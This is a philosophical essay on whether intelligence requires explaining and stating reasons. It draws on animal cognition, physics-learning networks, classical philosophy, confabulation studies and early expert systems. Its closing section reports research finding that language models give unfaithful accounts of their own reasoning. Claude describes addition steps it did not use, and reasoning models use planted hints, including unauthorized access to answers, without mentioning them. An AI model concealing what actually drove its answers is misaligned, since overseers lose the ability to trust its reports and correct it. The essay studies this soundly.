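The barometer shows that something can predict well without explaining anything. But it is a poor example of prediction without intelligence, because it also predicts only one thing, never learns, and doesn't use its prediction.

New Caledonian crows are a better test of premise 1. They can get food floating out of reach in a tube of water by dropping in stones to raise the water level. In experiments, they have preferred tubes of water to tubes of sand, and sinking objects to floating ones. It would be strange to call these birds unintelligent, even though no crow has ever *said* what could not be the case.

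Chomsky and colleagues could reply that a crow that ignores the floating objects has some wordless grasp that they would not work. This is reasonable, and it fits their own account of the child, who builds a grammar "unconsciously". But they would then have to give up the requirement that an intelligent being be able to state its explanations, and an unstated explanation in a neural network might count too.

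They could instead reserve "true intelligence" for the kind that produces science. Their conclusion would then be that language models cannot do science, but the models could still be at least as intelligent as a crow. Calling explanation the "mark" of intelligence doesn't show that intelligence requires it. Grey hair is a mark of age, but some old people don't have it.

### A network that predicts orbits

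Premise 2 is easier to test, for example in astronomy. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately but did not explain why the planets move that way. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his law of gravity also explains the tides and why apples fall.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also finds Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. It predicted them extremely well, even for solar systems it had never seen. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was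 about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by looking at how it generalised from a few examples. A physicist who saw a few measurements of the force on a planet would expect the rest to follow the law. The researchers trained the network a little more on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the others, which it did poorly.

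They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one sun and one planet, and had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance, and in one of those three it was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

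The network could not have learned the planets' masses from their orbits, which may make the comparison seem unfair. A planet twice as heavy is pulled with twice the force but also needs twice the force to change its motion, so it follows the same path. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, both of which move noticeably, and the network failed again.

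So a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law that governs what it predicts. Whether a network can ever learn the law by training for prediction is a separate question.

### How to get from Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. The network learned only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Distances on this map were inaccurate, so the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

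Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. It then predicted simplified orbits better than networks that used bins. They trained versions that could use different numbers of past positions, and tested how accurately a simple probe could read the shape of the ellipse and the force from each version's activity. On the scale in the table, 1 is a perfect reading:

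| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network had Kepler's solution, and with two it had something close to Newton's. Two positions are enough for Newton because, over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms on the right keep the planet moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends its path towards the sun, and the acceleration is proportional to the force. A network that has only two positions can't fit a long curve, so it has to compute how the path bends.

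This is a qualified counterexample to the claim that machine learning only describes and predicts. The network with 100 positions predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of errors. Training a network for accuracy would therefore not have favored Newton's solution if both solutions were available. The researchers, who already knew Newton's law, limited the network to two positions. Also, finding the force with a probe does not prove that the network uses it.

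The two kinds of solution give different predictions when something unprecedented happens. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. The planet's speed is √(*GM*/*r*), where *M* is the sun's mass, *r* is the planet's distance from the sun and *G* is a constant. The speed it needs to escape is √(2*GM*/*r*), and halving *M* lowers that to the speed the planet already has. Someone who could only continue ellipses would expect the planet to go round as before. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the underlying mechanism to deal with cases very unlike its training data. But even their Newtonian network would probably fail with the lighter sun, because every sun in its training data had the same mass.

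### Can language models answer causal questions?

Because networks trained only on coordinates have no exposure to written physics, Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, together with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. Someone who suspected gravity could have checked by multiplying each known value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, which always gives the same number. Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so they apparently failed to recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

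In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 about 10,000 questions covering Pearl's three levels, some about invented causes so that remembering facts would not be enough. It got a little over 60% right, and about 70% when prompted to work through a causal analysis step by step. The questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored about half. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to current ones, but even GPT-4 could answer some questions that go beyond association.

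The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked Chomsky's essay soon after it appeared, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He discloses that he was on leave at OpenAI at the time. Chomsky and colleagues had suggested that a language model might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people. Aaronson reports that he tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which seemed to interpret it correctly from the context. He answers the objection that a language model can learn that the earth is flat by asking how any learner could avoid false beliefs if it received false data.

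These are good replies to the examples, but Aaronson's list of Chomsky's complaints leaves out the central one, about explanation. A commenter on his blog raised it, arguing that a model that cannot imagine how things might have been different only *seems* to make true claims. Aaronson answered sarcastically that models must then only seem to write working code. That is a fair answer about code, because a program works or fails regardless of how it was produced. But an explanation can sound right and be wrong, as Chacón Sartori found when models improved a compiler and gave the wrong reason for their success.

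In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues found evidence against the claim by Chomsky and colleagues that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They trained small language models on English and on altered versions that no human language resembles, such as English with the words shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more easily, though this does not prove that they have a universal grammar.

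### A proof and the reason a theorem holds

Mathematics provides a different kind of test for premise 2, because theorems could not have been false. It also shows that a proof can be correct without explaining much.

If two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the remaining 62. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement, but nobody who read the list of failures would learn why they all failed. They fail because each domino covers one black square and one white one, while removing opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proof also shows that dominoes cannot cover the board after *any* two squares of the same colour are removed, and that the same is true of a ten-by-ten board.

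On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 groups of related results. They include claimed solutions to several famous problems. OpenAI also supplied versions of many results in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

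Some of the work was wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew them because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

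Even after Lean checks a proof, someone still has to verify that the code matches the paper. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean version does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

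Mathematicians disagree about how much they can learn from the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", but Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better than others at citing people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era.

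One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that the proof has not yet been verified. In it, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that the result has simplified his own work, but he does not know whether anyone understands the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that in mathematics it is crucial to know why as well as what. Kim can use the result as an engineer uses a formula from a handbook. If it is true, he has gained knowledge without much understanding of why it is true.

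That is stronger evidence about Kim's understanding than about the model's. An unreadable proof may contain a good idea that is badly described, or it may be a long series of correct steps with no guiding idea. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. The summaries may help mathematicians look for guiding ideas, but they may not accurately describe how the model reached its results.

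It would be better evidence if other people could take an idea from one of the model's proofs and apply it elsewhere, as they can with the colours of the chessboard. There may already be an example. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it announced in May, has already inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but mathematicians can check the claim by reading that work.

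If even a few of the new proofs are correct, they are strong evidence against the claim that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". A model could not have copied a proof that nobody had written, and a checked proof shows that no exceptions are possible. The proofs are weaker evidence that models can explain causes. A model might be much better at proving a theorem about a fluid's equations than at explaining why a river floods.

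Whether they meet Deutsch's standard depends partly on where the ideas came from. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies. Several mathematicians, however, suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did pose them, it chose some of its own problems, which is part of what Altman described to Deutsch.

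## Whether intelligence requires being able to give reasons for what one does

In Altman's example, the model worked out a theory of gravity and could also describe how it did so. Many people think that an intelligent being must be able to explain at least its ordinary actions, and that a system that cannot say why it did something did not do it intelligently. Versions of this idea are much older than computers.

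### Cooks, doctors and labourers

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that cookery is not an art but a knack ("habitude" in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), because cooks cannot explain the things they use or state the cause of any of them. Doctors, by contrast, have studied the patient's nature and the reasons for their treatments. According to Plato, cooks rely on routine and a memory of what usually happens, and critics now say something similar about language models.

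Sharples (1994) remarks in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* that cooks might well be indignant at this. A cook who salts aubergines because salt draws out the water can say why she does it, so she would meet this part of Plato's standard. But Plato also complains that cookery aims at pleasure and ignores what is good for people.

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle similarly distinguishes experience from art. Someone with experience remembers that a certain remedy helped Callias, and then Socrates, when they had a certain illness. Someone with the art knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, and why. Aristotle compares manual labourers to lifeless things that act without knowing what they do, "as fire burns", except that labourers act from habit. The master craftsman knows the causes, and his ability to teach is a sign of this.

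But Aristotle is describing wisdom, and he doesn't say that people without it lack intelligence. He calls bees intelligent, although he thinks they can't be taught. He also admits that people with experience often succeed where people with only a theory fail. The patients in his own example are "phlegmatic or bilious", terms from a theory of bodily fluids that turned out to be false. A doctor who could explain a fever by that theory was probably no better at curing it than one who just remembered what had worked.

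Plato and Aristotle mainly want an explanation of the subject matter. But a doctor may have a correct theory of fevers and still not realise that she chose a drug because a salesman left a sample on her desk.

### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* gives the example of a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying the lawn, he can answer that he wants to get rid of the weeds. If she asks why he is putting grass killer on it, he can only say that he didn't know he was. He is intentionally spraying the lawn, but he is not intentionally killing the grass.

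The question also fails to apply to the jerk that people sometimes give as they fall asleep. But it does apply when the answer is "for no particular reason". Anscombe compares this with asking how much money someone has in her pocket, which is a good question even if the answer is "none". She adds that intentional action would not exist if people *never* had any answer other than "for no particular reason".

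In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien calls this approach "strikingly social". Anscombe did not think that only a being that can answer questions can act intentionally, though the approach may seem to imply this. She observed that we ask why a cat is crouching and creeping along, and answer that it is stalking a bird, although the cat cannot tell us its intentions.

None of these three philosophers therefore held the view that critics of AI often take for granted, which we can set out as follows:

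1. *Intelligent action is guided by reasons.*
2. *Whoever is guided by reasons can state them.*
3. *Therefore, whatever cannot state its reasons does not act intelligently.*

The first premise is plausible if acting for a reason means responding to a relevant fact, as the physician responded to the rash, but the second is much harder to defend.

### Ryle's regress

It may seem plausible because we imagine that an intelligent person first thinks of a principle and then acts on it. If so, she should be able to report the principle. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked this picture in a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*. His main argument has these steps:

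1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, some principle about how to act.
2. Considering a principle is itself an act, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may think of an excellent principle that has nothing to do with her position.
3. So before she can consider that principle intelligently, she must consider another principle about which principles to consider, and another before that.
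4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before making a move.
5. Therefore, if the supposition were true, nobody could ever do anything intelligently.

If every intelligent act got its intelligence from an earlier one, Ryle says, it would be like a world in which everyone has to borrow money and no one has any to lend. So some acts must be intelligent in their own right.

He finds a second regress between considering a principle and applying it. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives the example of following written instructions, which requires knowing what a screw is and how to turn a screwdriver. If every skill depended on instructions, a person would need further instructions for using the first set, and so on for ever.

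The regress removes the main reason for believing that people who are guided by reasons must always be able to state them, but it does not directly refute that claim. A driver may brake without thinking and still be able to say afterwards that a child ran into the road. If people can act intelligently without first thinking of a principle, we have to find out by observation how often they can put their reasons into words.

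Some later philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that Ryle's regress does not refute the claim that an intelligent agent grasps certain facts, since she can grasp them without stopping to consider them. But this view does little to help the critic of AI, because on Stanley and Williamson's account a cyclist knows that a certain way of riding is a way to ride a bicycle, yet may be able to identify it only by getting on and saying "like this".

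### Knowing more than one can say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words. His examples include recognising a face and riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes her upright again. The faster she is going, the gentler the curve has to be. At a lean of 5°, the curve needs a radius of about 10 metres at 3 metres per second, but about 42 metres at 6 metres per second. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

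There may not be anything in the cyclist that corresponds to this rule, since a moving bicycle partly balances itself. Catching a ball is a clearer case. Fielders judge whether to run forwards or backwards by how the angle of their gaze changes as they watch the ball. In *Implicit Knowledge and Motor Skill*, Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (2010) asked people how this angle changes during a catch, and most could not say. Many failed to recognise the right description even just after catching a ball, and some confidently chose one that would have guaranteed a miss. They were using the angle to catch the ball without being able to give it as their reason.

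People can also lose much of their language and keep the ability to reason, which matters because someone might object that catching a ball is a bodily skill, unlike intelligent thought. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. The men had great difficulty with grammar but could do basic arithmetic and solve problems with brackets, in which the order of the steps matters. They could write down their working, and a defender of the second premise might count that as stating their reasons. If so, "stating" no longer requires language, and a crow that ignores floating objects and picks up a stone may be showing its reason too.

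Daniel Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities whose owners don't know why they work. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will get more food, but the chick doesn't know this. Termites build elaborate mounds without an architect or a plan. In Dennett's view, comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of simpler competences, so we should not expect a sharp line between animals that have it and animals that don't.

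The cuckoo is a weaker counterexample than the fielder. In a loose sense, there is an evolutionary reason for its behaviour, but that reason does not guide the chick, which will also heave out other small objects placed in the nest. The fielder changes direction when the angle changes. Since neither can explain what it does, we have to see how each behaves when the relevant facts are different to tell which is guided by a reason.

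### What people say about their own choices

Most adults can give a reason for nearly everything they do. Psychologists have found that these reasons are sometimes false, even when people sincerely believe them.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and at the same time showed a snow scene to the right half. He then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow scene, but when they asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call an invented explanation a *confabulation* when the speaker believes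 it.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people often do something similar. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer those further to the right:

| Position, from left to right | Share of shoppers who chose it |
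|---|---|
| First | 12% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 31% |
| Fourth | 40% |

No shopper gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly all said no, and some looked at the interviewer as if he were mad.

In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Students said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to what caused their choices, and instead rely on general ideas about why anybody would choose such a thing. An outside observer could have made the same guess.

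The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. If position had no effect, about 25% of the shoppers would still have chosen the last pair, so position may have made no difference to many of the 40% who did. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect shows up only when people are compared, and each shopper knew only about her own choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) add that the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. A shopper who keeps switching to the next pair unless it seems worse will end up with the last one, and she can truthfully say that she was comparing their quality.

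Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided some of these problems by changing the outcome of individual choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of the trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. Some people explained their choice by features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any, so they cannot have been his reason for choosing her.

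This effect is called choice blindness. It does not show that people never know their reasons, since the choices were unimportant and the participants may have forgotten which face they had picked. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 but had an interviewer help participants recall in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people also give better reports if they think aloud while solving a problem than if they explain themselves later.

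A follower of Anscombe might object to the whole line of research. Singh explains that for Anscombe, a reason makes sense of an action from the agent's own perspective and is not a cause of it. A shopper who says she liked the feel of the stockings has told us how she saw her choice, even if their position caused it. Donald Davidson replied to Anscombe in 1963 that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. A man may love his rich aunt and also hope to inherit her house. If he visits her only because of the house, love is not why he goes, although it would make sense of the visit. According to Davidson, the reason he acts on is the one that causes him to go. We need to know which reason that is to predict whether he would still visit if his aunt left the house to someone else.

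Keil and Leonid Rozenblit (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, tried to write step-by-step explanations of some of the devices, and then gave themselves lower ratings. Ratings did not fall in this way for procedures such as baking biscuits, or for the plots of films. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) found the same drop when people tried to explain political policies, but, contrary to an earlier study, explaining the policies did not make people's opinions more moderate. These experiments concern people's explanations of a subject, not their reasons for their own choices.

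If critics of AI accept any sensible-sounding reason, the man who praised the earrings passes their test, and so does any fluent chatbot. If they insist on the reason that actually made the difference, people will quite often fail the test and still be intelligent. Requiring reasons makes most sense when someone has deliberated. A woman who has spent a week comparing mortgages can usually say why she chose one, because she put her reasons into words as she went.

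Queloz and Beckmann point out that if a person can't explain a subject, we can reasonably say she doesn't really understand it, but that applying the same rule to language models is risky because their abilities are less closely connected than a person's.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule isn't written down inside it, but something inside it plays the rule's role and causes the behaviour. This is less than explicit knowledge, where a program looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France", but more than conforming to a rule, which requires only that the system behave as the rule describes. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs, for example, might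 conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils.

Davies set three conditions:

- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity.* When several answers depend on the same fact, the same internal mechanism must help to produce them all.
- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs with similar meanings must share some property that brings this mechanism into use.

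Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical part to set off the mechanism. Budding replies that the representations only need to be close together, as they are in language models.

Her main evidence for causal systematicity is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activity until it no longer gave the right answer about, for example, the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. They found that MLP layers in the middle of the network were important. They then altered the connections in one of these layers so that the model placed the tower in another city. The change usually carried over to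 differently worded questions about the tower and mostly left other facts unchanged. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the change would have affected its answer to only one question.

Budding treats this evidence as preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified by the tracing, so a fact may be spread over several layers. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since it need not involve beliefs or concepts.

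Budding's use of "tacit" differs from Polanyi's. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word more as he did, for knowledge that is hard to express in language. GPT-J can easily state where the Eiffel Tower is, but its knowledge is tacit in Budding's sense because an engineer cannot simply read the fact off the network. Still, her account supports the case against the second premise, because it describes how something in a system can guide many answers even if the system has no stated rule to consult. To say why it gave one of those answers, a model would need information about its own workings as well as about Paris.

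### Two programs that could explain themselves

If being able to state one's reasons were enough for intelligence, computers would have had some intelligence in about 1970. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved simulated blocks and pyramids around a table in response to typed commands. It also kept a record of its goals. If a user asked why it had picked up a pyramid, it could answer that it was clearing the block underneath. If the user kept asking why, it gave the goal behind each previous goal until it reached the user's original command, which it then gave as the reason.

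SHRDLU's answers were faithful because each one gave the goal that had actually led to the action. They were far more faithful than the explanation given by the man who liked earrings, but SHRDLU could do nothing outside its table of blocks.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, gave advice on serious bacterial infections. It used several hundred rules that connected facts about the patient with possible bacteria and treatments. When it asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type "WHY", and MYCIN would show the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also type "HOW" to see which rules had led to a conclusion. In a test on ten cases of meningitis, expert judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for specialists at Stanford.

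MYCIN performed well in its field and could report its reasons correctly. Its weakness became obvious when William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could report that it had rejected the drug because the patient was seven, but it had no information about why age mattered. Tetracycline can permanently stain teeth that are still developing. A student who learned the rule from MYCIN would not know what to do if a child's life depended on the drug, whereas a doctor who knew the reason could see that saving the child mattered more than preventing the stains.

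Aristotle would have placed MYCIN with the labourers, even though it could explain itself. Its explanations were also easy to provide. An engineer could make a thermostat display the message "I turned on the heating because it was below 20 degrees", and the message would be true, although the word "I" may not apply to a thermostat.

### What giving reasons is good for

Giving reasons is still important, even if some intelligent beings cannot do it, because it can make a large difference to teaching. For a long time, chicken-sexers learned their trade mainly by practice. With the help of a very experienced sexer, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) worked out where to look on the chick and which shapes to look for, then gave written instructions to people who had never done the job. On a set of difficult photographs, these beginners went from slightly better than guessing to about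 the level of professionals. Aristotle was right that someone who knows the cause can teach, but the difference in shape had helped the professionals before anyone wrote it down.

A faithful account of one's reasons matters more for correcting mistakes than a persuasive one. A doctor who saw that MYCIN was applying a bad rule could tell its programmers which rule to change. Suppose a judge rejects an asylum claim because he dislikes the applicant's manner, but sincerely says it was because her dates were inconsistent. Better evidence about the dates will not improve his next decision. Scientists also need explanations because colleagues who know why a result is supposed to hold can look for conditions in which it would fail.

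Robert Brandom gives reasons a larger role: he thinks that nothing has concepts unless it can take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he imagines a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it does not treat its words as implying that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green. When a person makes the same claim, others can hold them to these consequences.

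That seems too strong as an account of intelligence, since it excludes crows and small babies. Brandom might answer that he is describing a capacity that only some intelligent creatures have. His view works better as an account of responsibility. Suppose a landlord turns down a tenant, saying that her income is too low. If he then accepts someone who earns less, she can demand an explanation. The reason he gave now limits what he can fairly do, whether or not it was his real motive. Anscombe describes a similar difference between a shopping list and a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list doesn't match it, the mistake is in what the shopper bought.

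Even a confabulated reason can affect a person's later choices. In a later version of the photograph experiment, Johansson and colleagues let people choose again between the same faces. Those who had been given a photograph of the face they had rejected, and had explained why they liked it, were now more likely to choose that face, so their preferences had shifted to match their false account.

An unexplained system can still be useful when a person takes responsibility for it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete account of how they work. The anaesthetist must be able to explain her choice of drug and dose, and must answer for it if the patient is harmed.

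## Whether language models can say why they gave an answer

SHRDLU and MYCIN could report their reasons because their programmers had built them to keep track of their goals and rules. A language model has no such record. When asked why it gave an answer, it produces an explanation one token at a time, as it produces any other text. The explanation may accurately describe what the model did, or only describe what people usually do.

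### How Claude added 36 and 59

In the 2025 study that traced a diagnosis of preeclampsia, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph, which maps how features contributed to an answer, showed two groups of features working in parallel. One group estimated the sum at around 92. The other dealt with last digits. It included a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which led to a feature for sums that end in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

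The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows a different one.

As a domain explanation, Claude's reply is faultless. Anyone who follows it can see why 36 and 59 make 95, and can add other numbers in the same way. As a self-explanation it is unfaithful, because it names a procedure that did not produce the answer. (It is right about one detail, since the 6 and the 9 did settle the last digit.)

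The difference matters for predicting when Claude will make mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, while a bad estimate could just as easily lead to 105. Carrying also works for numbers of any length, whereas the method on the graph needs an estimate accurate to within about ten, which is much harder for 35,836 + 41,259.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written, and to add because training strengthened whatever connections led to correct sums. Nothing required those connections to match the explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model produces its explanation in a further run through the network, after it has given the answer. Nothing guarantees that this run uses the information that led to the answer, so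 the model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

An attribution graph is incomplete, so the researchers could have missed a carrying step in Claude's network. But they had evidence for the method they described, and Claude's reply is not evidence against it, because a model that had only read about carrying could have given the same reply. When Anthropic announced the work, it said there are limits to what one can learn by talking to a model, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

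### When a justification is enough

Claude may have done nothing wrong, since it gave a good justification for its answer. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that someone who asks "Why did you say that?" is asking for a justification, not a trace of the mechanism. For example, a teacher who asks a pupil "Why did you say 95?" usually wants to see that 95 is right, and would not expect a report on the pupil's neurons.

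This is a fair account of many conversations. A reader who can check a proof doesn't need to know how its author thought of it. But a reader who wants to use an explanation to predict what the model will do next needs to know what led to its answer. Suppose a model advises a doctor to send a patient home and mentions his normal blood test. The test is a good reason to send him home. If the model gave that advice because of the word "anxious" in his notes, however, it may also advise sending the next anxious patient home, whatever his blood test shows, and a doctor who has read only the justification won't expect this.

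Choi's own definition of knowledge depends on the mechanism too. He measures a system's "intelligence density" as

log *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of a complete description of it. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and bigger tables do worse. A rule for multiplying numbers of any length keeps the same description however many products it gives, so its density grows without limit. Choi says that such a system knows multiplication, whereas the table has only memorised it. But a table could come with an excellent stored explanation of long multiplication, so reading the explanation would not tell us which kind of system gave the answer.

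*What Would Falsify It?* goes further. People use a model's explanations of its own answers to find faults in the model, to judge whether its stated reasons are its real ones, and to get a justification they can trust. According to the paper, all three uses are unsound if the explanation has no causal connection with what produced the answer. That seems too strong for justifications, since carrying the 1 shows that 36 + 59 = 95 however Claude reached the answer. The warning does apply to a user who cannot check the justification and believes it only because it came from the model that gave the answer.

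### Hints that models use but do not mention

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer. Models trained to reason write out their working first, and the answer partly depends on it, so the working might be a better guide to their reasons. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions in two versions, one with a planted hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or data attached to the question that included the answer. In a more troubling case, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was there, the hint had probably influenced its choice. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

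Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For hints that involved doing something improper, the figures fell to 20% and 29%. The working that left out the hint tended to be longer than the working that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In some of the working that left it out, the models argued in detail for a wrong answer that they would not have chosen without the hint.

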